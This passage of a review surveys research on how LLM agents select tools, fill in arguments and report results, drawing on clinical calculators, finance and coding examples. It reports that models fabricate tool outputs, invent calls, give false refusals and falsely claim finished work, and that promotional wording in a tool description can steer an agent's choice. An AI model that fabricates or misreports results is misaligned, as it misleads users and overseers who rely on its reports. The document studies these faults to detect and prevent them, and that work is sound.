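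| Error type | Example | Can code detect it without an answer key? |
|---|---|---|
| Function that does not exist | Calls `kidney_function` when the tool is `creatinine_clearance` | Yes |
| Argument name that does not exist | `releasestart` instead of `startyear` in a film search | Yes |
| Argument of the wrong type | The text "True" instead of the value true | Yes |
| Invalid format | A call with a missing bracket | Yes |
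| Repeated call | The same failed search three times | Yes |
| Wrong argument value | Jokes about the workplace for a user who wanted jokes about food | Rarely |
| Too few calls | Looks up a film but not where to stream it | No |

A feedback program in ToolScan checked for the first four types of error and sent the model corrections to make. Strict mode now prevents most of them. It cannot prevent a missing call or a wrong value that fits the schema, and only someone who knows what the user wanted can recognise those errors.

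The most common error was making too few calls. Models often answered the first part of a request and stopped, or confused two similar functions. ToolScan has no separate error type for choosing a real but unsuitable function, so it mostly counts that mistake as too few calls. Models with similar success rates can differ widely on this error. GPT-4 completed 73% of the requests and GPT-4o 70%, but on a scale where 1 means no missing calls, GPT-4 scored 0.84 and GPT-4o only 0.59. The newest models in the test date from early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, though the error types still apply.

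### How a description steers the choice

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, tested whether the wording of a tool's description alone can change which tool a model chooses. For requests that needed one tool, they offered the model two copies of it that differed only in the description and a digit at the end of the name.

The most effective single edit added a sentence that called the tool the "most effective function for this purpose" and urged the model to call it whenever possible. An earlier version of the paper, *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gives the figures. GPT-4.1 used the edited copy correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of more than seven to one. Combining several edits raised the ratio above eleven. Claiming that a tool was "actively maintained" made GPT-4.1 use it four times as often as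 the original, and adding "Developed by Google" increased its use by 43%. Adding an example of how to call the tool, the only one of these edits that gave useful information, increased its use by 13%.

The order in which the tools were listed also affected which one the model used. When the two descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, never used the second tool correctly. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders to keep this bias out of the other results.

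None of these edits gave a user a worse answer, because both copies did the same thing. Such edits could do harm when the tools differ. Suppose a hospital's agent can call two kidney calculators on different servers, one using the Cockcroft-Gault formula and the other using a newer equation that the National Kidney Foundation recommends for dosing. If the owner of the older calculator adds a sentence of praise to its description, the agent may start calling it instead of the newer one, and both calculators would still pass all their unit tests.

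A better description can also give a model good reason to choose a tool. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) analysed 10,831 MCP servers and found widespread faults in how they describe their tools. When several servers offered the same function, models were up to 260% more likely to select one that met the paper's standard for descriptions. For vague requests, an accurate statement of what the tool does mattered most. The more specific the request, the more the model needed complete information. Developers who describe their tools clearly are therefore also competing for selection with those who exaggerate.

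Developers can check the choice with structural tests, which look at the call instead of the answer. Kulikowski (2026), in *Evals for WebMCP*, gives Google's advice on such tests for websites that offer tools to agents. On a pizza shop's site, for example, "I'd like a small pizza" should lead the model to call `set_pizza_size` with the value "Small". Kulikowski recommends giving the model every tool the site would offer at that moment, because a model that always picks the right tool when it is the only one available may pick a similar tool when given both. The tests should also include indirect requests, such as "I want all of the meat on my pizza", which require the model to work out which toppings are meat. For the kidney calculator, an indirect request could be "Does Mrs K need a lower dose?"

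### Calls to tools that do not exist

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, tested whether models notice that they lack the tool they need. They selected 296 tools from an existing benchmark and wrote two requests for each, which the model could not answer without that tool. In one test, the user asked for the tool by name, but the model had no tools. In the other, the user described a task, and the model had only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both tests, the model should say that no suitable tool is available. A second language model judged the replies and counted invented calls as errors. It also counted direct answers as errors, since the model could not have known the answer without the tool.

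One model was asked to look up a restaurant's address with a tool it did not have. It replied that it had used the tool and found "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether training a model to reason makes this worse. In the central experiment, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to train Qwen2.5-7B to use tools. One version had to write out its reasoning before each call, and the other called tools directly. The table shows how often both versions failed, and how often two pairs of much larger models did.

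| Model | No tool available | Only an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before this training | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Trained to reason, then call | 90.2% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 17.6% | 42.6% |
| Kimi-K2 | 1.0% | 15.5% |
| Kimi-K2 Thinking (reasoning) | 4.4% | 21.3% |

The reasoning version was worse in every pair that Yin and colleagues compared. Training on school mathematics without tools also raised the rates, which makes it less likely that the small model had simply learned to call tools all the time.

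The jump to 90.2% is still weaker evidence about reasoning than it looks. The reasoning version also learned its training task much better, with a reward of 0.45 against 0.28, so the two versions differ in how much the training changed them as well as in whether they reason. The training tasks always supplied the tools the model needed, so nothing in training taught it to decline. In the large models, reasoning added 2 to 9 percentage points. Kimi-K2 Thinking, the best of the large reasoning models, failed far less often than the small model did before any extra training.

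Telling the trained model to use only the tools provided barely reduced its failure rate with no tools, from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of replies, which taught the model to prefer an honest refusal to an invented call, reduced the rate to 55.8%. But the model's reward on ordinary tool tasks also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34.

In a working agent, code can reject a call to a tool that is not on the list, but not a call to a listed tool that is irrelevant, if the arguments fit. A developer can check for both problems by switching a tool off. For example, if the laboratory database is disconnected and a user asks for Mrs K's latest creatinine, the agent should say that it has no way to look it up.

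### Searching for gaps in a description

A tool can be the right choice and still fail because its description leaves out something the model needs. *ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) searches for such gaps automatically. It builds on fuzzing, in which a program generates many inputs to find ones that break the software under test. Ordinary fuzzing tends to produce strings that an agent would never send in response to a user's request, so ToolFuzz turns the failing inputs into plausible requests.

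The first half of the method looks for requests that make the tool return an error:

1. A fuzzer analyses the tool's code to learn what syntax it expects, generates inputs, and keeps those that cause an error. In a map-search tool, it found that queries of 100 characters or more fail, a limit that the description did not mention.
2. A language model tries to call the tool with each failing input, using the description. If the model refuses, the description already rules that input out, and ToolFuzz discards it.
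3. A model turns each remaining input into something a user might ask, such as a request to locate places at a very long address.
4. The agent handles the request. If the tool returns an error, ToolFuzz records the request as a failure.

The second half looks for requests that get a wrong answer without any error:

1. A model uses the description to write a template, such as "Find [venue] near [city]", and fills it with synonyms.
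2. The agent answers every version. ToolFuzz checks whether the agent passed the same arguments each time and whether the tool returned the same output.
3. A model answers the requests several times without the tool, and the majority answer becomes the expected one. Another model rates how closely the agent's answer matches it on a scale from 1 to 10.
4. ToolFuzz flags the requests only if the arguments differ, the outputs differ and the rating is too low.

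With the map tool, "Find supermarket near SJ USA" returned ten results, but "Find grocery store near San Jose" returned none, and the agent told the user it could not find any grocery stores there. Comparing the two answers is metamorphic testing applied to a whole agent. The tester can see that they cannot both be right, even without a list of San Jose's shops.

Milev and colleagues tested 32 tools from LangChain, a popular library for building agents, and 35 tools that they wrote themselves. All but two of their own tools were for the search for errors. For comparison, they asked GPT-4o to invent difficult requests, first from a tool's description alone and then with its source code as well. They read every request flagged as getting a wrong answer to see whether the answer really was wrong:

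| Method | Requests tried | Flagged | Really wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFuzz | 2,521 | 1,156 | 622 |
| GPT-4o with the description | 7,308 | 124 | 11 |
| GPT-4o with description and code | 9,701 | 178 | 15 |

46% of ToolFuzz's flags were false alarms, compared with more than 90% for both simpler methods. A developer will find about one real problem for every two flagged requests they read, which is a reasonable use of time.

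One gap in a tool's description can cause many wrong answers, so the 622 wrong answers are not 622 separate faults. Milev and colleagues also counted distinct failures in the search for errors, where ToolFuzz found 41 and the simpler methods found 38 and 42. ToolFuzz's advantage there was that it needed only about a sixth to a ninth as many requests. Nobody checked the requests that ToolFuzz did not flag, so the number of wrong answers it missed is unknown. The method also needs a model that can guess roughly what the right answer looks like, which is possible for a question about supermarkets but not for one about Mrs K's latest creatinine.

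The clearest case is a PubMed search tool. A user asked for papers from 2020 on cancer and RNA technology. The agent searched for "cancer RNA technology 2020" and got a paper from September 2024. PubMed has a syntax for publication dates, but the tool's description did not mention it, so the agent put the year in with the other search words. After Milev and colleagues added the syntax to the description, the agent restricted the search to 2020 and got a paper from November of that year. They did not have to change the tool itself, and a unit test that used the date syntax would have passed even with the old description.

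They then had a model repair descriptions automatically, using the failed requests as examples, and measured how many tasks an agent completed:

| Tools | Original description | Rewritten without the failures | Rewritten with the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line terminal | 21.5% | 25.4% | 30.4% |
| File management | 22.2% | 30.1% | 33.4% |
| GitHub | 62.6% | 64.5% | 68.8% |

The repaired descriptions raised success by 6 to 11 percentage points. Part of that gain came simply from having a model rewrite the description, and the failed requests added another 3 to 5 points. The GitHub benchmark has only 54 tasks, so its gain was about three tasks at most. All these experiments used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which date from 2024. Newer models may guess missing details more often, but no model can reliably guess an undocumented limit of 100 characters.

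### Reading the patient's note

Medicine has some of the best evidence on wrong argument values, because researchers can label the correct inputs for a clinical calculator. *MedCalc-Bench*, a 2024 benchmark paper, sorted the errors of models that calculate without a tool. A model may not know the formula, may take the wrong values from the patient's note, or may get the arithmetic wrong. With a correct calculator, the model doesn't need to know the formula or do the arithmetic, but it still has to take the right values from the note.

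In *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations* (2025), Goodell, Chu and colleagues measured how much calculators made for the task help LLM agents. Wrong answers fell from 88% to 16% for agents based on Llama models, and from 64% to 4.8% for agents based on GPT models, according to *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*. The calculators worked better than letting the model look up the formulas or write its own code, but the Llama agents still got about one answer in six wrong.

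In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, Zhong, Luo and colleagues (October 2026) had GPT-5.5 write a program for each of the 55 calculators in a corrected version of MedCalc-Bench. They trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to read each note and fill in the arguments. On 1,100 test notes, the system got 954 answers right and 146 wrong. In 80 of the wrong cases, the small model had misread at least one value. In the other 66, all the values matched the labels but the result was still wrong, which the researchers attribute to the tools GPT-5.5 wrote.

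One of the 80 involved the HEART score, which estimates the risk of a serious heart problem in patients with chest pain. The note described a 47-year-old man with diabetes and high blood pressure who took atorvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The model recorded that he did not have high cholesterol. From that input, the calculator correctly counted two risk factors rather than three and returned a score of 4, while the benchmark's answer is 5.

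One of the 66 was a programming error that unit tests should catch. A program for converting steroid doses searched the drug's name for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". Because "hydrocortisone" contains "cortisone", the program treated it as cortisone and returned 4.89 mg of dexamethasone instead of about 6 mg. Zhong and colleagues had checked each program on eight randomly chosen examples, which they acknowledge may not run every branch. A test with one dose of each steroid would have found the error. Some of the model-written calculators that Jin and colleagues tested in AgentMD also failed unit tests.

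The division into 80 and 66 is imprecise. When Zhong and colleagues gave the same programs the labelled values directly, the programs got 94.9% of cases right, with only 56 wrong answers. At least 10 of the 66 must therefore have come from something other than the program's behaviour on the labelled values. A likely explanation is that some extracted values counted as correct but reached the program in a form it did not handle, such as a different unit or date format. Testing the model or the tool alone can miss this kind of fault because it lies between them.

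Other results from the same study show how much the answer depends on what happens before the calculator runs. The programs are identical in the first four rows:

| Source of the arguments | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Human-checked labels | 94.9% |
| Trained Qwen3-8B | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-8B without the extra training | 83.7% |
| Trained Qwen3-8B without the schema and examples | 79.2% |
| No calculator (trained Qwen3-8B answers directly) | 69.5% |

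The trained model got 97.5% of individual values right, but its final answers were less accurate. The calculators need about six values each on average, and one wrong value can make the answer wrong.

Stronger models read notes better. Krohn-Grimberghe gave GPT-5.2, with search and tools, the 198 cases that a weaker model had failed even when given the calculators' rules. GPT-5.2 solved 140. Of the other 58, 19 involved errors in the benchmark and 10 were ambiguous, according to the audit. If GPT-5.2 also solved every case that the weaker model had solved, the remaining 29 would be its only errors in 1,100 cases, or 2.6%. Krohn-Grimberghe concludes that the benchmark should score how well models extract the values and use the tools, instead of testing whether they remember formulas.

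### Several calculators for one patient

Most of these tests tell the model which calculator to use. A clinician may only say what the result is for, and may need more than one calculator. *MedCalc-Pro* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 2,268 cases and 77 calculators. In 1,048 cases, the request names a single calculator. In 1,158, the model has to find all the relevant calculators for a stated goal, such as assessing a patient's risks of stroke and bleeding before prescribing a drug that prevents clots. The remaining 62 cases are nested, meaning one calculator needs the result of another.

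The researchers' own agent, using the 2025 open model gpt-oss-120b, got 80.2% of scores right when the request named the calculator and 59.5% when the agent had to find several calculators. Its selection score, which penalises both missed and unnecessary calculators, fell from 99.6% to 60.0%. In the nested cases, the agent got 87.1% of the intermediate results right but only 75.8% of the final ones.

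Zhao and colleagues also classified the errors:

| Error | One calculator | Several | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search did not find the right calculator | 7 | 321 | 2 |
| Model did not select it | 0 | 460 | 2 |
| Model selected an unnecessary one | 0 | 102 | 8 |
| Wrong value | 468 | 116 | 27 |
| Wrong unit conversion | 75 | 55 | 0 |
| Wrong category | 386 | 66 | 23 |

With a single named calculator, 99% of the errors were in the arguments. With several calculators, 79% were in the choice of calculators. In the nested cases, most errors were again in the arguments. The best tests to add therefore depend on how clinicians phrase their requests. A team should concentrate on testing whether the agent reads the note correctly if its users always name the calculator, but should first test whether the agent finds the right calculators if they describe a goal.

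These counts should be treated with some caution. The paper says the researchers examined 50 errors by hand, but the table contains 2,118, so they must have classified most in another way. It is also debatable which calculators are correct for each case. Most cases with several calculators combine existing benchmark questions about the same patient, with a goal that a language model wrote afterwards to fit them. An agent loses marks if it picks another calculator that a clinician would find useful.

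The agent was also less accurate with calculators that take more arguments. It got 68.9% of scores right for calculators with up to three arguments, 54.0% for those with four to seven, and 42.8% for those with more. This is another reason to have code fill in any arguments the hospital's record already contains.

### Testing how the model reads a note

Zhong and colleagues write the process as two functions. Leaving out some of the inputs, they are:

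z = Extract(note, question)

y = Execute(tool, z)

Here z stands for the arguments and y for the result. A unit test supplies z itself and checks y. Suppose the model misreads Mrs K's age as 73. The calculator returns 39.5 mL/min, which is the correct clearance for a 73-year-old with her other values, so a unit test with those arguments would pass. More unit tests would not catch the misreading, because none of them contains the note.

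To detect the mistake, the developer can collect realistic notes, have clinicians label the correct arguments for each, and compare the labels with the arguments in the model's call. Zhong and colleagues found that misreadings were concentrated in calculators that need clinical judgement, where a condition may be implied, denied or part of the patient's history. The labelled notes should include many such cases, as well as notes with two creatinine results or a weight without a unit.

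Tests need to compare the arguments as well as the final result. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) points out that MedCalc-Bench's 5% tolerance can hide a missed patient factor or a misapplied formula. Mrs K's 39.5 is within 5% of 41.3, so checking only the final answer would not catch the wrong age. In the MedCalc-Pro cases with a single calculator, the agent got 80.2% of scores right but reached only 53.6% on the measure of extracted values. Some of that gap may come from harmless differences in format, but some correct scores probably rested on wrong inputs.

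Labels can be wrong as well. The benchmark's label required the model to infer high cholesterol from atorvastatin, but doctors also prescribe statins to people with diabetes whose cholesterol is normal, and this patient had diabetes. Two clinicians could reasonably label that note differently. If they do, the agent should ask instead of choosing for them.

Labelled notes can only be used before release, since nobody has labelled tomorrow's patients. During use, the agent can show each argument next to the text it came from:

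```
age          70           "Mrs K, 70F"
sex          female       "Mrs K, 70F"
weight       132 kg       "wt 132 on admission"
creatinine   1.2 mg/dL    "creat 1.2 mg/dL, today 07:40"
```

A clinician who sees only a clearance of 90.9 has little reason to doubt it. With this list, the clinician can see that the note gives no unit for the weight and that the model guessed it. Code can also catch invented values by checking that each quotation occurs in the note and contains the number in the argument. This check would miss a genuine quotation about the wrong thing, such as a creatinine result from two years ago, so the quotation should include the date.

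Facts that the note does not mention are harder to show because there is nothing to quote. Zhong and colleagues told their model to record "false" for any yes-or-no condition that was absent. The calculator therefore receives "false" both for a patient whose cholesterol is normal and for one whose note never mentions cholesterol. Allowing "not stated" as a value, as with the unit of weight, would distinguish the two cases.

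MedCalc-Pro's agent does this kind of check automatically. Before a calculator runs, code checks that every argument is present and has a permitted type, category and unit, and the agent then compares the values with the original note. If something doesn't match, the agent extracts the values again. When Zhao and colleagues removed all these checks, the share of correct final results in the nested cases fell from 75.8% to 64.5%, and the accuracy of the extracted values fell from 88.5% to 68.8%. They did not test removing only the comparison with the note, so its separate effect is unknown.

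## Does the answer report what the tool returned?

Suppose the model has read Mrs K's note correctly and the calculator has returned 41.3 mL/min. When the model writes the answer, it can still get the number wrong, add a diagnosis that the calculator never made, or leave out a warning. In other cases, the model may skip the calculator and write a plausible number from memory. The clinician sees only the finished answer, so they may mistake any of these errors for the calculator's result.

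### Skipped calls and ignored results

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measured how often models make such errors. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks, 200 each in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Three quarters of them need a tool, and the rest are common-knowledge questions that the model should answer directly. The tools are mocks, and Soni chose their results to contradict what a model probably remembers. For example, a share-price tool might return $247.83 for a company whose price in the training data was around $180. If the model answers $180, it did not use the tool's result.

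Each response gets one label. The four failure labels are:

- **Tool-skip:** The model makes no valid call to the tool it needs.
- **Result-ignore:** It calls the tool, but the answer does not use the returned data.
- **Output-fabrication:** It calls the tool, then adds invented details such as a date or a percentage.
- **Unnecessary tool use:** It calls a tool for a question that needs none.

A rule-based program and two language models labelled every response, and the majority decided. Here are six of the 19 models in the main comparison:

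| Model | Used the tool correctly | Skipped it | Ignored the result | Fabricated output | Called a tool needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.33% | 11.80% | 1.74% | 0.13% | 0.81% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.68% | 12.08% | 4.43% | 0.81% | 0.80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.28% | 15.64% | 4.41% | 0.67% | 0.00% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.14% | 14.17% | 5.48% | 1.20% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.58% | 24.23% | 11.17% | 2.02% | 77.73% |
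| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.32% | 20.64% | 30.43% | 1.61% | 98.39% |

Grok-4.3 had the highest rate of correct use, at 86.33%. Every model except Llama-3.1-8B skipped calls more often than it ignored and fabricated results combined, and Grok-4.3 did so more than six times as often. When Grok-4.3 did call the tool, it used the result properly about 98% of the time. Developers who know that a request needs a particular tool can therefore prevent most of these failures by forcing the call.

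The skipped-call label covers refusals as well as answers from memory, and one of the judges also applied it when the model called a different tool. Soni does describe some clear cases of answers from memory. Two small models that Soni left out of the main comparison never made a valid call, yet some of their answers began with "Per" and a tool's name, followed by plausible values. APEXA's execution guard would miss these answers because they contain no text of an attempted call.

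Models ignored tool results most often in finance, where the median rate was 12.24%, compared with 0.68% in cybersecurity. Models may rely more on memory for a well-known share price than for an obscure software flaw. But both rates come from the rule-based program alone, which can misclassify a faithful paraphrase as an ignored result, and the program and the two judges agreed least on finance.

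The traps make errors visible, but probably also make errors more common than in ordinary use. No model remembers Mrs K's creatinine, so it has no remembered value to confuse with the laboratory's. The benchmark tests only whether the answer matches what the tool returned, so a model that repeats a false share price from the tool is marked correct. None of the 19 models tested is among today's strongest.

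### Additions and omissions

An answer can use the result and still mislead. Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHACE*, gave four small open models conversations in which a tool had already returned its result, and had each model write the answer. Other language models then judged the answers and sorted 2,155 faulty ones by type. The examples below are invented:

| Fault | Share | Example |
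|---|---|---|
| Leaves out something the user asked for | 32.7% | Gives the clearance but not the date of the blood sample |
| Adds something the result does not support | 29.8% | "Her kidney function has been declining" |
| Claims or offers an action that no available tool can perform | 23.3% | "I have sent this to the pharmacy" |
| Contradicts the result | 14.2% | 43.1 instead of 41.3 |

A program that compares the numbers in the answer with the tool's output would mainly catch contradictions, the least common type.

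Omissions are especially hard to detect because the answer contains no wrong words to point at. Ivanov and colleagues score detectors from 0 to 100 with F1, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi 2.6 scored between 38 and 58 on omissions when simply asked to find the errors. A much smaller model scored 93 after training on ToolHACE's own examples, but only 13 to 41 after training on other collections of false statements. One procedure produced both the training and the test examples in ToolHACE, which may explain much of the 93, so a hospital should not expect a score that high on its own agent's answers.

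### What the model writes after a tool fails

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, studied how models answer when a tool returns nothing usable. They used fault injection, which means deliberately making a tool fail or return a false result to see how the agent responds. They wrote 1,024 requests for exact values from 16 kinds of fictional internal system, such as bank accounts, staff records and medical results. The model had to call the tool, and every call returned the same unusable response, so retrying could not help and the only honest answer was that the value was unavailable.

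Suppose a user asks for an account balance and the tool returns `#Zx!!`. A response is honest if it reports that the service returned an unreadable value. It is a fabrication if it invents a balance, such as $4,182.30, or presents `#Zx!!` as the balance. It is an unfaithful refusal if it gives a false reason for not answering, such as having no access to balances. The dishonest rate combines fabrications and unfaithful refusals. Sethi and colleagues also had a category for values given with a warning, but only one of 5,111 responses fell into it.

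The main results cover 688 of the requests. The other 336 asked for something outside the tool's stated purpose, so a refusal on those grounds would have been true. The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a typical prompt telling it to base its answer on the value the tool returns. It gave dishonest responses to 14.10% of the requests (97 of 688), and all but one of these were fabrications. The rate depended heavily on how the tool failed:

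| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| `[REDACTED]` in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| Garbled text in place of the value | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated information | ok | 18.6% |
| A response without the needed field | ok | 14.0% |
| An empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error | error | 0.0% |
| A timeout | error | 0.0% |

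The model reported every signalled failure honestly. All of the dishonest responses followed silent failures.

The 14.10% is an average over eight equally common failure types, two of which the tool reported as errors. The average for the six types it didn't report is 18.8%. An agent whose tools usually fail with a clear error message would do much better, and one whose tools often return redacted values would do worse.

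The 45.3% probably overstates the danger of redacted values. An answer such as "The balance is [REDACTED]" counts as a fabrication, but a user would see at once that something was wrong. Sethi and colleagues do not give separate rates for invented values and repeated placeholders, but the highest rates occurred where the tool returned a placeholder that the model could repeat. Outdated information is more dangerous because a two-year-old creatinine result looks like a current one.

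Removing the instruction about tool output lowered the dishonest rate only to 10.17%. Sethi and colleagues also read the standard prompts of nine frameworks for building agents. None of the prompts included instructions for handling a tool error or an unusable result. When they tested three of these prompts with the same model, the rate was 24.67% with CrewAI's, 13.41% with LlamaIndex's and 12.06% with smolagents'. CrewAI's prompt has the most strongly worded requirement for a final answer, which may explain its high rate. The comparison is loose, however, because the CrewAI and LlamaIndex tests used a simpler procedure and included the requests outside the tool's purpose.

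### Making the model declare a failure

The remedy that worked best was an addition to the prompt that requires the model to declare, before it answers, whether it obtained a usable value. If the laboratory database returns garbled text for Mrs K, the response should look like this:

```
retrieval_status: FAILED
The laboratory database returned an unreadable creatinine result for Mrs K.
```

This reduced dishonest responses from 97 (14.10%) to 6 (0.87%). Two other changes added an instruction to verify the tool's output but no way for the model to declare failure, and the rates with those changes were 4.51% and 6.54%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs an explicit alternative to answering.

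A program can read the status line and stop the answer from reaching the user. In more than 99.6% of responses marked FAILED, the text below the line was an honest report. Almost half of the responses that omitted the line were fabrications, so the program should also block answers without one.

The addition is a short paragraph, though Sethi and colleagues describe it as a single sentence. It lists what counts as a failure, including errors, empty results, redacted placeholders and unreadable text, and the list closely matches the failures in the benchmark. The researchers confirmed the effect on eight kinds of system that they had not used to choose the wording, but the failure types were the same. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the list, and a tool that fails in a way not listed could still mislead the model.

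They tested the status line only with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. Three other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two sizes of gpt-oss, also fabricated values. Telling them to verify the output helped. The effect was smaller inside the frameworks' own prompts. Dishonest responses fell from 28.29% to 6.09% with CrewAI on the eight reserved systems, from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex, and from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents.

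The experiment also cannot show what harm the line does when tools work, because every tool response in it was unusable. A model that marks valid creatinine results as FAILED could still get a perfect score on this benchmark, even though it would be useless on a ward. A developer who adopts the line should run the same requests with working tools and count the false alarms.

If the developer controls the tool, it is better to make the silent failure explicit, for example by having the formatter return an error when the creatinine field contains a word instead of a number. Sethi and colleagues leave this approach for future work, but their results suggest it would help without changing the model or its prompt.

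### Claims of finished work

The same problem occurs when the agent's task is to do something rather than look something up. The agent fails at a step, works around it, and reports that it has finished. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts. The model found 6,623 descriptions of agents departing from what users expected and sorted them into 23 categories. In 679 descriptions (10.3%), the agent had misreported its own actions, making this the fourth most common category. One user found that an agent had reported updating all 15 files but had left one unchanged.

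The 10.3% is a share of complaints and does not show how often agents misreport their work. Most of the posts came from communities for programmers and people who run their own models. Users also cannot complain about false reports they never noticed. Mittal and colleagues then showed example failures to 73 experienced users, who tended to rate failures as more serious when they expected them to be harder to notice. Misreported actions were among the failures they considered both serious and hard to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, so the ratings for any one category are rough.

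When an agent had misrepresented something, users most often proposed checking its work by hand. One programmer now reviews every code change instead of relying on the agent's summary. A clinician who asks for a clearance has no changes to review, and recalculating the clearance by hand would defeat the purpose of using the agent.

In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) look for signs of a false report inside the model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called internal representations, from which it produces the next word. Xu and colleagues recorded these numbers at every step while three small open models worked on tasks with files and web pages. Some tasks were impossible by design, for example because a file was unreadable. People labelled whether each final report claimed success that the record of the run did not support. Xu and colleagues then trained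 a simple statistical classifier on 3,210 labelled runs, 940 of which had false reports, to estimate the risk of a false report. The classifier combines the numbers from the first step, up to three recent steps and the current step.

The classifier distinguished faithful from unfaithful runs better than GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-V3.2 did when judging the run's text. Given one run of each kind, it assigned the higher risk to the unfaithful one 91–93% of the time, compared with 83–84% for the better judge on each model. Neither judge is a strong model by current standards, so a stronger one might do as well as the classifier. The classifier can also work during a run, and unfaithful runs already showed a higher average risk before the agent wrote its report.

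When the estimated risk passes 50%, MCAIR has the agent review what it has actually done and disclose any failure or substitute source. This cut the rate of unfaithful reports with all three kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Qwen3-8B | With MCAIR | Gemma 3 12B | With MCAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urges the agent not to give up | 80.9% | 19.7% | 57.9% | 18.4% |
| Neutral | 73.6% | 16.4% | 57.9% | 19.3% |
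| Asks for honest reports of failure | 33.1% | 9.8% | 37.7% | 14.0% |

Asking for honesty takes almost no effort and more than halved Qwen's rate of false reports. MCAIR cut the remaining rate by roughly half or more for both models, but at least one report in eleven was still false. These rates come from tasks designed to tempt the agent to misreport.

 The measure covers only overstated success, so it would not reveal an agent that had become too timid and reported finished work as unfinished.

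A hospital that uses a commercial model over the internet cannot apply this method itself, because the provider does not give it access to the model's internal representations. The classifier also estimates only whether a claim of completion is false. It was not trained to detect when an agent runs the calculator but misreports the result, such as by writing 43.1 instead of 41.3.

### Letting code copy and trace the values

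The surest way to get a number into the answer unchanged is to stop the model from typing it. The model writes a placeholder, and ordinary code replaces it with the value from the tool's output:

```
Mrs K's creatinine clearance is {{call_2.clearance_ml_min}} mL/min.
```

If the second call never ran or returned an error, the code has no value to insert and can withhold the answer. It can also reject any digits the model wrote itself, so a memorized or invented number cannot appear beside the placeholder. Developers can unit-test all of this code.

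When the model writes its answer freely, a program can check its claims against the tool's output afterwards. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the agent's software creates a receipt for every tool call, recording the tool, the time, the number of results and key facts from the output. The software signs each receipt with a secret key that the model never sees, so the model cannot forge one. In its answer, the model cites a receipt for each claim and labels the claim, for example as direct tool output, an inference or a statement that nothing was found. A program then checks each claim against its receipt and flags mismatches, such as an answer that mentions five emails from Alice when the receipt records three.

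In a test with 1,800 scenarios, the system caught 94.2% of references to calls that never happened, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. It added less than 15 milliseconds per response. Basu created the errors by editing correct answers, for instance by changing a 3 to a 5, and models' own errors may be less clear-cut. If the model labels "Alice seems worried" as an inference, the program checks only that there are emails from Alice, not that she sounds worried.

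*TRACER* (2026) ties each sentence of an answer to a particular tool call and an exact passage from its output. Ordinary code could check that the passage occurs in the output. Deciding whether the passage supports the sentence takes judgement, and the paper uses a language model for that.

### Right number, wrong meaning

A number can come straight from a tool's output and still be the wrong answer. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) asked agents 540 questions about documents that companies and investment managers file with the US financial regulator. One question was how many shares of Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which appears in a filing as the holding of one firm in the group. The group's total was 2,854,645.

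Zhu and colleagues therefore check whether each number's digits and any arithmetic match the source. They separately check whether the number refers to the company, quantity, period, unit and scope stated in the answer.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and arithmetic match | 99.0% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Number has the claimed meaning | 93.8% | 94.7% | 84.6% |
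| Passes the first check, fails the second | 6.2% | 5.3% | 14.9% |

These models almost never miscopied a number. Between 68% and 82% of their failures were numbers that passed the first check but failed the second. For questions about the combined holdings of a group, about 91% of the numbers passed the first check, but fewer than half passed the second.

The design of the study accounts for part of this pattern. The first check ignores scale, so it accepted "$0.54 million" for a balance of $542, an error that a stricter comparison would catch. Correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs also counts as a failure of meaning. The agents had to use a fixed search program, which often did not return all the passages they needed, so they may never have seen the other firms' holdings. The group questions cover only nine groups. A financial analyst who reviewed 360 of the numbers found that the automatic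 scorer made mistakes in both directions. Overall, the analyst estimated that 88.0% of the numbers had the right meaning, slightly below the scorer's 90.6%.

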